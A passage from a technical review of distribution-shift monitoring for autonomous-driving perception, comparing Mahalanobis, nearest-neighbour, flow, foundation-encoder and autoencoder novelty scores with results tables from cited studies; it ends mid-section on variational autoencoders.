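A segmenter predicts a class for every pixel, so class-based distances can also be computed pixel by pixel. In *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, Angus, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) computed a Mahalanobis distance at each position in the last hidden layer of PSPNet, a segmenter they had trained on Cityscapes. A frame's score could be the average of these distances or the share of pixels beyond a fixed distance.

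Their results show that a ranking of scores on one task may not hold on another. On SUN, a varied collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, the Mahalanobis distance beat two scores based on the network's output probabilities, as it had in image classification. On images of Indian roads, where the task was to separate auto-rickshaws from cars, it did worse than both. One of the two, ODIN, had the advantage of being tuned on unfamiliar images, but the other was just the highest class probability.

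### When the covariance matrix has no usable inverse

A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries to estimate. If there are no more reference frames than features, the matrix has no inverse, because the frames do not vary in some directions of feature space. Hashemi and colleagues fitted their intervals to 500 Cityscapes images, which would be too few for a full covariance matrix of 512 features. Video makes the problem worse because consecutive frames are nearly the same, so 10,000 frames may contain only a few hundred distinct scenes.

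An invertible covariance matrix can still be ill-conditioned, meaning that the variance is far larger in some directions than in others. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.0001. A deviation of 0.1 in the second feature gives a distance of 10, which is large enough to trigger an alarm, even though the tiny variance may be due to chance in the training sample.

Shrinkage corrects this by mixing the matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix *I*:

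*S*λ = (1 − λ)*S* + λ(average variance)*I*

With λ = 0.1, the second variance in the example rises from 0.0001 to about 0.2, and the same deviation now gives a distance of 0.22. This is an improvement if the small variance was an estimation error, but if the feature really varies that little on ordinary roads, shrinkage has removed good evidence of a shift. A sensible way to set λ is to check that held-out ordinary frames have about the same distances as the frames used for fitting.

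Engineers can also reduce the number of features. Angus and colleagues added a layer to PSPNet that cut the features at each position to 32. The mean overlap between predicted and true class areas barely changed, from 0.672 to 0.670. They did not test the distance on DeepLabV3+, a segmenter with a much larger feature extractor, because doing so needed too much memory.

Principal component analysis requires no change to the network. It finds the directions in which the reference vectors vary most and discards the rest. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that this improved the Mahalanobis distance on convolutional image classifiers in 50 of 64 paired comparisons. Other scores use what the projection discards. ViM combines the class scores with the size of the part of the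 feature vector that lies outside the main directions. In the same experiments, scores that measure this discarded part were among the best on vision transformers, a newer type of image network. So there is no general answer to whether the directions with little variation are useful for detecting shift.

### One Gaussian, several, or nearest neighbours

The features of driving data may form several clusters, which a single Gaussian can't represent separately. Suppose a feature is around −3 in day frames and around 3 in night frames, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group and equal numbers of both. A single Gaussian fitted to all the frames has mean 0 and variance 10. A frame with the value 0 gets a distance of 0, the lowest possible, although hardly any reference frame resembles it. A typical night frame gets a distance of 0.95.

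A Gaussian mixture fits several clouds at once. With weights *w*ₖ, means *m*ₖ and covariance matrices *S*ₖ, its novelty score is the negative logarithm of the density:

*s*(*v*) = −log Σ *w*ₖ 𝒩(*v*; *m*ₖ, *S*ₖ)

In the example, a mixture with two components puts the frame at 0 three standard deviations from either group. However, a mixture needs a covariance matrix for every component, each estimated from only part of the data. Müller and Hein write that mixtures have worked in small experiments that changed how the network was trained, but that nobody has successfully added them to already trained networks at the scale of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and more than a million images.

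The nearest-neighbour score does not assume any particular shape for the distribution of reference vectors. The monitor stores these vectors and scores a new frame by its distance to the *k*th closest. The frame at 0 would be far from nearly all stored vectors and get a high score. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) scales each vector to length 1, then uses *k* = 50 for a dataset with ten classes and *k* = 200 for one with a hundred. In driving data, 50 neighbours could all come from the same five seconds of video, so a single odd recording could give low scores to a whole region of feature space. Thinning the recordings before storing their vectors reduces this risk and saves memory. Storing 100,000 vectors of 512 numbers takes about 200 MB, compared with about half a megabyte for one Gaussian.

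Nearest neighbours did slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance in Becker and colleagues' test but worse on average in Müller and Hein's. Keser and colleagues use similar scores on features from separate pre-trained vision models, and other groups have tested mixture scores against errors in maps and driving plans. For a detector's own pooled features, a single Gaussian with shrinkage is a reasonable baseline. A large gap between its results and those of nearest neighbours on held-out data would suggest that the reference data form more than one cluster.

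### Feature collapse

A distance between feature vectors cannot detect a change in the image that leaves the features unchanged. For example, a neuron might compute the difference in brightness between two neighbouring pixels. If their values are 0.9 and 0.5 by day and 0.5 and 0.1 at dusk, the activation is 0.4 both times. If every neuron in the layer worked this way, a uniformly darker street would have the same feature vector, and no choice of covariance matrix or *k* could distinguish the dusk frame from the daytime one.

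Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe the general form of this problem as feature collapse. A network trained to recognise classes can discard much of its input, so unfamiliar inputs may produce features similar to those of familiar ones. Discarding information is often useful. For example, a detector that ignores overall brightness may also work at dusk, in which case the shift that the monitor misses is harmless. Missing an unknown vehicle whose features resemble those of cars is much worse, because the distance is small even though the detector's output is wrong.

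One group of remedies makes the network preserve distances, so that for any two inputs *x* and *x*′

*a*‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *b*‖*x* − *x*′‖

with *a* above zero. The lower bound rules out collapse. Many networks contain residual layers, which add a correction *g*(*x*) to their input. If *g* never stretches a distance by more than a factor *c* below 1, the layer's output keeps at least 1 − *c* of every distance. Spectral normalization aims for this by scaling down the layer's weights during training. The weakness, as with Cheng's Δ, is that differences in pixel values are a poor measure of how different two street scenes are. Other remedies force the features to retain information, for example by training a second branch to reconstruct the input from them. Either way, the engineer has to retrain the perception network.

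Postels and colleagues tested both kinds of remedy on segmentation models for driving, using a Gaussian mixture fitted to the hidden features to compute the score. They measured how well the score separated misclassified pixels from correct ones on corrupted Cityscapes images and on simulated drives in which the sun got lower and the rain got heavier.

| Score | AUROC, corrupted Cityscapes | AUROC, simulated dusk and rain |
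|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the output probabilities | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Mixture, distance-preserving network | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Mixture, reconstruction branch | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The mixtures did worse than an ordinary output score, and one did worse than chance. Finding wrong pixels is a different task from finding shifted frames, and in the same group's tests on image classifiers, methods of this kind were competitive at detecting unfamiliar images but bad at predicting errors. Stronger regularisation clearly improved error prediction only with the reconstruction branch, which is more worrying for the remedies.

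*Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) uses the term for a different failure, in which nearly all features of a driving segmenter ended up near the prototype for "road" during training. The segmentation became much worse while the AUROC still looked acceptable, which is a good reason to check the perception output alongside the monitor's score.

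### Rejecting pixels on four driving datasets

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) ran the most extensive test covered here of Mahalanobis scoring on real driving data, in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*. They used three segmentation networks that others had trained on Cityscapes: PSPNet, DeepLabV3+ with a large backbone (ResNet101), and DeepLabV3+ with a small one (MobileNet-v2). For each of 19 classes, they fitted a Gaussian to the output vectors of up to a million correctly classified training pixels. They scored a new pixel by the distance of its output vector from the Gaussian of its predicted class. The output vector has one number per class, so the score measures distance between outputs, and the results are only weak evidence about hidden features.

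Rejecting the most distant pixels should leave fewer errors among the rest. Risk is one minus the intersection over union (IoU), the area that both prediction and label assign to a class divided by the area that either assigns to it. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that remain. Henriksson and colleagues set a hypothetical safety requirement of at most 15% risk and at least 50% coverage. They used six evaluation sets from four collections: Cityscapes, KITTI-360 from Karlsruhe, A2D2 from south-eastern Germany, and BDD100K, which they divided into American and Israeli images.

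| Evaluation set | Images | PSPNet IoU before rejection | Coverage at 15% risk, PSPNet | Coverage, DeepLabV3+ small | Coverage, DeepLabV3+ large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 500 | 82.48% | 99.19% | 98.18% | 98.67% |
| KITTI training | 49,004 | 74.41% | 94.59% | 62.22% | 98.31% |
| KITTI validation | 12,276 | 72.81% | 86.19% | 46.36% | 93.48% |
| A2D2 | 41,277 | 59.38% | 0.27% | 0.01% | 42.66% |
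| BDD100K USA | 3,281 | 46.86% | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.61% |
| BDD100K Israel | 362 | 45.07% | 0.16% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

Rejection worked best where the initial risk was lowest. On Cityscapes validation images, PSPNet started with a risk of 17.5%, and rejecting less than 1% of the pixels brought it down to 15%. On KITTI validation images, it started at 27% and could still keep 86.19% of the pixels. On American BDD100K images, the initial risk was above 50%, and reaching 15% meant discarding nearly every pixel. The AUROC of PSPNet's distances fell from 0.89 on Cityscapes validation to 0.63 on BDD100K. Even the best of the three networks would have needed an allowed risk of 28.59% to keep half the pixels of the BDD100K sets.

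Henriksson and colleagues call a set in-distribution if some threshold meets both requirements. By that definition, the KITTI validation set is in-distribution for PSPNet and out of distribution for the smaller DeepLabV3+, so the classification depends on the network's performance as much as on the images. The large DeepLabV3+ also narrowly missed the requirement on A2D2 and would have passed with an allowed risk of 15.24%. Some of the risk probably comes from differences in labelling, because A2D2 divides certain classes more finely than Cityscapes and a disagreement between the two labelling guides counts as an error.

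The coverage figures are also a best case, because Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds for each image, between that image's smallest and largest distance. They acknowledge that this is infeasible in operation. A car would need one threshold fixed in advance. Because the thresholds are scaled to each image, the sweep also treats a frame in which every pixel is far from its Gaussian the same as one in which every pixel is close. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the average distance would have flagged BDD100K frames as a group.

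Stricter rejection did not always help, either. On several sets, PSPNet's risk rose as the threshold tightened, because the rule removed correct pixels faster than wrong ones. A safety argument that assumes stricter rejection lowers risk would fail on those sets.

### Scores for whole driving frames

In *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, a master's thesis supervised at Volvo Cars, Chen and Wang (2025) trained YOLOv5s, a small object detector, on images from the driving simulator CARLA. They then measured the Euclidean distance between a frame's backbone features and the centre of the training features. They preferred the detector's own backbone to a general-purpose network because it processes the frame in the same way as the detector and avoids computing features a second time.

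Frames from Town10, a simulated city centre, had distances of about 180 to 200. Frames from other simulated towns had distances between 220 and 260, and unrelated COCO photographs between 260 and 280. Chen and Wang suggested a threshold near 240, which separates Town10 from the photographs but falls in the middle of the range for the other towns. It is also unclear how useful alarms above this threshold would be. The thesis describes a detector trained on seven towns but treats Town10 as the reference, so some alarms would be for places the detector had been trained on.

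Adding more noise to the frames raised the distance and lowered the detector's IoU, which is the pattern a useful monitor needs. The test of the threshold is less convincing. Among noisy frames with distances between 235 and 245, removing the flagged ones raised the mean IoU from 0.0284 to 0.0354. This is a relative gain of 25%, but both values are so low that the detector was failing with or without the flagged frames. The whole study was done in simulation, with artificial noise as the main disturbance.

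Becker and colleagues provide evidence from real weather, but their score needs extra training. They point out that detector training encourages features to ignore image quality, so they trained a small additional branch to respond to it. The branch learned to give similar vectors to different pictures with the same artificial damage. Its novelty score is one minus the cosine between a frame's vector and the average vector of clean images. On corrupted COCO pictures, its AUROC was 0.89 at the lowest corruption strength and 0.97 at the highest, far above the AUROCs of distance scores computed on ordinary YOLOv10-m features. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the branch was trained on damaged images, although not with identical corruptions, whereas the Mahalanobis distance uses only clean ones.

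On real driving images from the Seeing Through Fog collection, the same branch separated bad weather from normal weather less well. The AUROC was 0.69 for heavy snow, 0.77 for dense fog and 0.79 for heavy rain. Adding synthetic weather to its training raised these figures to 0.72, 0.82 and 0.87. On another collection, the AUROC for dense fog was 0.91 without synthetic weather and 0.97 with it, so results for the same kind of weather can vary a lot between collections. Becker and colleagues did not test the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour scores on real weather, so the results for those scores on artificial corruption may not carry over.

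### Different networks, different winners

Müller and Hein compared feature scores on 44 ImageNet classifiers, and the Mahalanobis distance varied enormously between them. On a set of photographs from unknown classes, it missed 58.2% of them with one strong network and 31.3% with another that was slightly less accurate at its own task. (These are FPR95 figures, with ordinary images as the positives.)

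They traced much of the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If features followed Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix, vectors of the same class would have nearly equal lengths. In the networks where the distance worked badly, lengths varied widely within and between classes, and short vectors got low novelty scores whatever the image showed. Black or single-colour pictures produce weak activations and so short vectors, and the monitor often accepted them. Night frames and dense fog also have little contrast, so this failure is worth testing for in driving. A monitor with one mean for all frames may behave differently, since a very short vector can be far from that mean.

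The remedy is to divide each vector by its length before fitting and scoring, *v*/‖*v*‖. For the network with the 58.2% miss rate, this reduced the rate to 31.3%. Averaged over all 44 networks and five sets of unfamiliar images, the results were:

| Score | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance after scaling to length 1 | 34.9% |

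Scaling helped all but three networks, and two of those already had well-behaved vector lengths. It takes little enough computation to try on any detector. But it discards the overall strength of the activations, which could be a sign of fog, so a comparison on driving frames should test detectors with and without scaling.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found no clear winner among 22 detection scores on smaller image collections. On convolutional networks, scores based on the gap between class scores did best for small shifts, and scores based on feature geometry became competitive as the shifts grew. On vision transformers, scores based on reconstruction or on the residual of a projection did best. Scaling improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on the main convolutional network and 61% on the transformer, but rarely made it one of the best scores. On ImageNet, however,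 the scaled distance was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more than any other score.

They also tried to predict the best scores from how tightly the training features cluster around their class means, without using any shifted images. The prediction worked well from one convolutional network to another, but for ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers it was only about as good as a random shortlist of the same length.

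The network's activation function alone can determine whether a score works. Some popular methods edit the activations, for example by removing the weak ones and amplifying the rest, and then compute a score from the network's output. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that one such method, ASH-S, had an AUROC of 0.90 on a ResNet and 0.27 on a ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. The amplification uses a ratio of sums that makes sense only if no activation is negative. ReLU guarantees this in the ResNet, but eight of the ten leading ImageNet models that Guglielmo and Masana list have final features that can be negative. The Mahalanobis distance does not require non-negative activations. On/off patterns are affected, however, because a negative activation in these networks does not mean that the neuron is off.

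All of these architecture comparisons used image classifiers. When a team replaces a detector's backbone, it has to refit the mean and covariance, and it should also compare the candidate scores again on driving frames.

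## Using a separate pre-trained vision model as the monitor

A monitor with its own image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a feature vector, does not need refitting when the detector changes. The engineer runs the reference frames through the encoder once and fits a score to the resulting vectors. In operation, the encoder processes each camera frame alongside the perception network and takes no input from it.

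### What a second network gains and costs

A separate encoder is useful in practice because it doesn't need access to the perception system's internal layers. A carmaker that buys the system from a supplier may receive only the object lists, and Keser and colleagues consider it impractical to rely on the internal layers in such cases. An encoder trained on millions of varied pictures may also respond to changes that a detector has learned to ignore, which would reduce the problem of feature collapse.

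Running a separate vision model adds computing time. On an Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics processor, Keser and colleagues measured 16 full-resolution frames a second for their best encoder and 64 for the fastest. A car with six cameras at ten frames a second would need almost four such processors to run the best encoder on every frame. They suggest processing only every *n*th frame or shrinking the images, but skipping frames delays alarms, and shrinking could erase small hazards.

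A separate encoder also has no information about which frames the perception network handles badly. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) gets this information from the detector's own features. It averages the feature maps from four stages of the detector's backbone and passes them to a small attention network, which learns how much weight to give each stage and predicts whether the detector has missed any object in the frame. The AUROC for predicting misses was 0.91 and 0.84 for two detectors on KITTI, and 0.80 and 0.72 on BDD100K. The extra computation takes less than a millisecond because the detector has already produced the features. However, LFA predicts missed objects rather than detecting distribution shift, and training it requires labelled frames that show where the detector failed.

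### An encoder trained only on driving images

A separate encoder does not have to come from outside the driving data. Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, trained one on unlabelled images from BDD100K. They treated every training image as its own class and trained the network to tell each image from all the others. The network produces a vector *v* of 128 features, scaled to length 1, and the probability that it belongs to training image *i* is

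*P*(*i* | *v*) = exp(*v*ᵢ·*v*/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ·*v*/τ)

where *v*ᵢ is the stored vector of image *i* and τ controls how sharply the probability falls as vectors turn apart. Training spreads the images over a sphere, and images that look alike tend to stay close together because they are the hardest to separate.

To score new frames, Ranjbar and colleagues fitted a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a round Gaussian:

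*p*(*v*) = *C* exp(κ *μ*·*v*)

Here *μ* is the mean direction of the training vectors, κ describes how tightly they cluster around it, and *C* is a constant. Since *C* and κ are the same for every frame, ranking frames by this likelihood gives the same order as ranking them by the cosine between *v* and *μ*. Any advantage over the simple cosine score therefore has to come from the encoder.

They trained the encoder on 12,454 daytime images in clear weather and compared it with the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. The AUROCs for separating other conditions from clear days were:

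| Condition | Autoencoder | Learned similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Rain by day | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Dusk or dawn | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Night | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All three together | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The learned similarity has a clear advantage only in rain. Some remaining errors come from the labels, because some images labelled as rainy look clear and vice versa. In another test, Ranjbar and colleagues removed all images with pedestrians from the training set and treated pedestrians as the novelty. The AUROC was 0.73, rising to 0.79 when the input included several consecutive frames and the driver's actions. Streets with pedestrians also tend to be busier and more built-up, so the novelty score may have depended partly on the setting.

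They also ranked images by novelty after training on the full dataset. The most novel included blurred and obstructed views, roadworks and rare signs, but also an image with unusual cloud shapes. Such clouds may well be rare in the data, but they are unlikely to affect a car detector. A plot for a segmenter trained on the same clear daytime images as the encoder shows segmentation loss generally rising with novelty, with a fair amount of scatter.

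### Four general-purpose encoders

Keser and colleagues used vision foundation models, which are large networks that other groups have trained on broad image collections for general use. They tested 19 versions from four families and left the weights unchanged:

| Family | How its developers trained it |
|---|---|
| CLIP | To match 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions |
| DINO | To produce consistent features for different views of the same unlabelled ImageNet picture |
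| DINOv2 | In a similar way on a larger collection, and also to fill in hidden parts of pictures |
| Grounding DINO | To find the objects in a picture that match a written phrase |

They fitted five scores to the feature vectors of the Cityscapes training images. The first averages a frame's cosine similarity to every training image, and the second measures its cosine similarity to the mean training vector. If every vector has length 1, these two scores rank frames identically, so comparing a frame with every training image is unnecessary. The third score comes from a one-class support vector machine, which maps the vectors into a space with more dimensions and finds the flat boundary that separates most of them from the origin by the widest margin. A frame's novelty score rises as its vector moves across this boundary towards the origin. The other two scores come from a Gaussian mixture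 and a normalizing flow.

### How a normalizing flow scores a frame

A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns a reversible transformation *g*. Training adjusts *g* until the transformed reference vectors roughly follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. The novelty score of a new vector is its negative log-density:

*s*(*v*) = −log 𝒩(*g*(*v*); 0, *I*) − log |det *J*(*v*)|

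The first term grows as the transformed vector moves away from the origin. In the second term, *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *g*, and |det *J*| is the factor by which *g* expands a small volume around *v*. Without this term, training could give every frame a low score by squeezing all vectors towards the origin.

Calculating the determinant for hundreds of features would normally be slow. Keser and colleagues used Real-NVP, a design that avoids the problem. Each of its layers splits the vector into two halves, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and computes

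*y*₁ = *x*₁,  *y*₂ = *x*₂ · exp(*a*(*x*₁)) + *b*(*x*₁)

where *a* and *b* are small neural networks. The step is reversible because *x*₁ comes out unchanged, which makes it possible to recompute *a* and *b* and undo the change to *x*₂. The logarithm of the determinant is just the sum of the values in *a*(*x*₁).

Suppose there are only two features. In reference frames where the first feature is 1, the second has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Here, a well-trained layer would have *a* = log 2 and *b* = −3, so that *y*₂ = 2*x*₂ − 3. An ordinary frame at (1, 1.5) moves to (1, 0) and scores about 1.6. A frame at (1, 2.5) moves to (1, 2) and scores about 3.6. The layer can use a different scale and offset for other values of *x*₁, so it can model a curved relationship between features that a single covariance matrix would miss. Shuffling the features between layers ensures that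 every feature is eventually transformed.

A flow must learn many weights to be this flexible, but Cityscapes has only 2,975 training images with detailed labels. Keser and colleagues tried flows with two, four and six steps and held back 20% of the reference data to choose between them.

### Results by type of shift

The table gives FPR95 for one version from each family, using the flow. Lower values are better.

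| Shifted frames | CLIP RN50x64 | DINO ViT-B/8 | DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | Grounding DINO SwinB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real road hazards (Lost and Found) | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Synthetic objects | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Light synthetic fog | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic lens flare | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic rain | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
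| Real fog | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Real night | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Real rain | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Real snow | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

Grounding DINO had the best results overall, but CLIP did better in real rain and slightly better in real fog and snow. DINOv2 missed more than half of the frames in dense synthetic fog and 80% of those with lens flare.

The synthetic rain puts drops on the lens, whereas the real rain images, which come from a collection of adverse-condition driving scenes called ACDC, mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped. The figure of 0.35 is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect a downpour. The reference data also changed. The dataset table in the longer version of Keser and colleagues' paper lists ACDC's own clear-weather images, instead of Cityscapes, as the reference for all four real conditions.

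The result on Lost and Found is surprisingly good for a frame-level score, given how small the hazards are. The score may have responded partly to differences from Cityscapes in the streets or the camera. The synthetic set avoids this problem because its objects were inserted into Cityscapes images. But image generation can leave traces, which might help explain why Grounding DINO missed only 2% of these frames, compared with 16% of those with real hazards.

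The choice of score matters as much as the choice of encoder. For Grounding DINO on synthetic objects, FPR95 was 0.82 with similarity to the mean, 0.58 with the Gaussian mixture and 0.02 with the flow. But the flow had the highest FPR95 with CLIP on Lost and Found, at 0.37, compared with 0.27 for similarity to the mean and 0.23 for the mixture.

### Does the monitor need a foundation model?

Keser and colleagues also tested seven existing methods on a segmenter trained on Cityscapes. Six did badly, with FPR95s between 0.60 and 0.99 on four kinds of shift. The exception was GradNorm, which measures how strongly the difference between the segmenter's class probabilities and a uniform distribution depends on the network's weights. This gradient is usually larger for familiar inputs.

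To separate the effect of broad training from that of the network's design, they also fitted flows to encoders of the same design trained only on ImageNet:

| Monitor | Lost and Found | Synthetic objects | Dense synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm, from the segmenter | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Nearest neighbours, from the segmenter | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
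| ResNet-50, CLIP | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| SwinB, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| SwinB, Grounding DINO | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The paper gives both 0.00 and 0.02 for Grounding DINO on synthetic rain. GradNorm nearly matched the best monitor on fog and rain without a second network, but it was useless for synthetic objects. A team that has access to its segmenter and is mainly worried about weather should try GradNorm before adding another encoder. The test should use real weather, because this comparison included only synthetic fog and rain.

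Broad training clearly helped with unfamiliar objects. For fog and rain, the evidence is mixed, since the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet did better than its CLIP counterpart on both. The poor nearest-neighbour result is weak evidence against using a segmenter's features, because it comes from one network. Schmidt and colleagues still computed their frame-level score by applying nearest neighbours and Gaussian mixtures to a segmentation network's own features.

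### Newer encoders and stable features

DINOv2's training collection included both Cityscapes and ACDC, so a lack of driving images does not explain its poor results. The reason may be that its features change little when only the appearance of a scene changes. *The Constant Eye* (2026) reports similar evidence for its successor, DINOv3. When the same driving scene was shown in several visual styles, the main patterns in DINOv3's feature maps stayed consistent, more so than those of an encoder used in an existing driving system. This stability helps a driving system, but in a shift monitor it could hide the shift, as feature collapse does.

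An earlier layer of the vision model may work better than the last one. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 for separating normal from adverse ACDC images using features from block 6 of 12 in a DINOv2 encoder. The method learns from known normal examples and an unlabelled mixture, so its result is not directly comparable with those of monitors fitted to normal images alone.

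### Keeping a quarter of the Indian images

Keser and colleagues then asked whether frames with low novelty scores are easier for a perception network. They used the Grounding DINO flow to rank images from the Indian Driving Dataset by their similarity to Cityscapes, then measured how well three segmenters trained on Cityscapes performed on the most similar images, using mIoU (IoU averaged over classes).

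| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58% | 45.85% | 34.22% |
| Most similar 75% | 44.73% | 46.81% | 35.40% |
| Most similar 50% | 46.86% | 48.35% | 36.59% |
| Most similar 25% | 49.38% | 50.52% | 38.36% |

The gains are modest but consistent across the three networks, so the score carries some information about errors even though the encoder has no access to the segmenter. Discarding three quarters of the images raised the ResNet-50's mIoU by less than six percentage points, leaving it far below the 82% that PSPNet reached on Cityscapes.

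A car can't discard difficult frames while driving. If it rejected 75% of all frames, another system or a human would have to take over for most of the journey, or the car would have to stop. Keser and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes a perfectly reliable handover to a perfectly reliable backup driver. The test shows that the monitor's ranking of frames is useful, but not that the monitor would be useful as an alarm with a normal threshold. Its FPR95 on the Indian images was 0.00, so a threshold that accepted 95% of Cityscapes frames would reject practically all the Indian images, including the quarter that the segmenters handled best.

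The monitor's score can reflect the driving system's performance if the reference frames come only from scenes the system handled well. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a monitor that stores feature vectors from such scenes and raises an alarm when a new frame is too far from all of them. The tests used simulated scenes with oddities such as a stop sign on a billboard or a truck carrying traffic lights. Engineers could add Indian streets that the system handles well to the reference set, which would stop the alarms there. They would first need a reliable way to tell which scenes the system had handled well, and the encoder would still have to separate difficult scenes from those in feature space.

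## Measuring how badly a camera frame is reconstructed

An autoencoder compresses a frame into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and then rebuilds the frame from that code. The code is too short to hold every detail, so during training the network learns to keep what it needs to rebuild the training frames. It should therefore rebuild similar frames well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as a novelty score. Training requires only ordinary frames, without labels or examples of shift. However, some unfamiliar frames, which can include foggy ones, are also easy to rebuild.

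### Rebuilding the picture from a steering network

In the early 1990s, a small neural network called ALVINN steered a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University using 30 by 32 pixel camera images. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau gave the network a second set of outputs that reproduced the image from the same few hidden neurons that determined the steering direction. Training took about three minutes, while a person drove a quarter to half a mile. The reconstruction error was 1 − *ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between the pixel values of the image and its reconstruction. Even in familiar situations, the reconstruction was sometimes uniformly brighter than the image or had more contrast. These differences change a squared error but not *ρ*.

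On a quarter-mile route that began as a one-lane path and became a two-lane street, the reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92 with the steering error. The control system slowed the vehicle when the reconstruction error rose. It also ran several networks in parallel, each trained for a different kind of road, and followed the one with the lowest reconstruction error. Pomerleau attributed the method's success to the small number of hidden neurons and the narrow range of training situations, whereas a modern detector has many more neurons and is trained on thousands of varied streets.

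In *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, Sämann and Gross (2023) used the same arrangement with a much larger network. They trained the segmenter DeepLabV3+ on 2,392 synthetic street images set at dawn, froze its weights and added a second decoder that rebuilt the image from its features. Pomerleau worried that the reconstruction task might force the network to store details it doesn't need for its main task, and freezing the weights avoids this problem.

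The peak signal-to-noise ratio, 10 log₁₀(1/mean squared error), measured the quality of each reconstruction. New dawn images mostly scored between 18 and 22 decibels, and images with other weather, seasons or lighting scored between 13 and 20. Single-frame scores overlapped, but averages over 50 frames separated the two groups completely. The score did not predict segmentation quality well. Among the shifted images, those with better reconstructions tended to have slightly worse segmentations.

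In *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, Lohdefink, Fehrling and colleagues (2020) trained a separate autoencoder on the same images as a segmenter. Their measure compares the distribution of reconstruction quality over many frames with the distribution on training data. Unlike Sämann and Gross, they found a strong rank correlation between their measure and segmentation quality. But a measure computed over many frames could rank whole collections correctly without showing which frames the segmenter gets wrong.

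A separate autoencoder can also control when a robot uses its learned model. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) describe a robot that navigates with a neural network in familiar surroundings and reverts to a cautious fixed behaviour when an autoencoder flags the camera image as novel. In familiar surroundings, it moved 50% faster than with the cautious behaviour alone. False alarms do little harm in this setup because they only slow the robot down.

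### What the error measures

A plain autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the frame *x* into the code *z*, and a decoder, which turns *z* into the copy *x*′. Training adjusts both to minimise the average squared error over the *n* pixel values of each ordinary frame:

*s*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

The same quantity is the novelty score of a new frame.

If the network is linear, its code captures the first principal components of the training data, the directions in which the frames vary most. Suppose each picture has two pixels, and their values in training are nearly equal and lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A one-number code can store their average. The picture (0.6, 0.4) is then reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.01, even though both values are within the usual range. The picture (1, 1) is brighter than anything in training but has an error of zero. Reconstruction error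 therefore measures how far a frame is from the set of pictures the decoder can produce, and some of those pictures may be nothing like the training data.

### Reading the code of a variational autoencoder

The code itself can reveal an extreme frame that the decoder copies well. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is designed to give ordinary frames codes that roughly follow a standard normal distribution. For each latent number *j*, the encoder outputs a mean *μ*ⱼ and a standard deviation *σ*ⱼ, and the decoder rebuilds the frame from a random draw. The training loss is

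reconstruction error + β Σ *K*ⱼ,  *K*ⱼ = ½(*μ*ⱼ² + *σ*ⱼ² − 1 − log *σ*ⱼ²)

where *K*ⱼ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution for that latent number is from the standard normal. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. A beta-VAE uses another value, and values above 1 encourage each latent number to represent a separate property of the scene.

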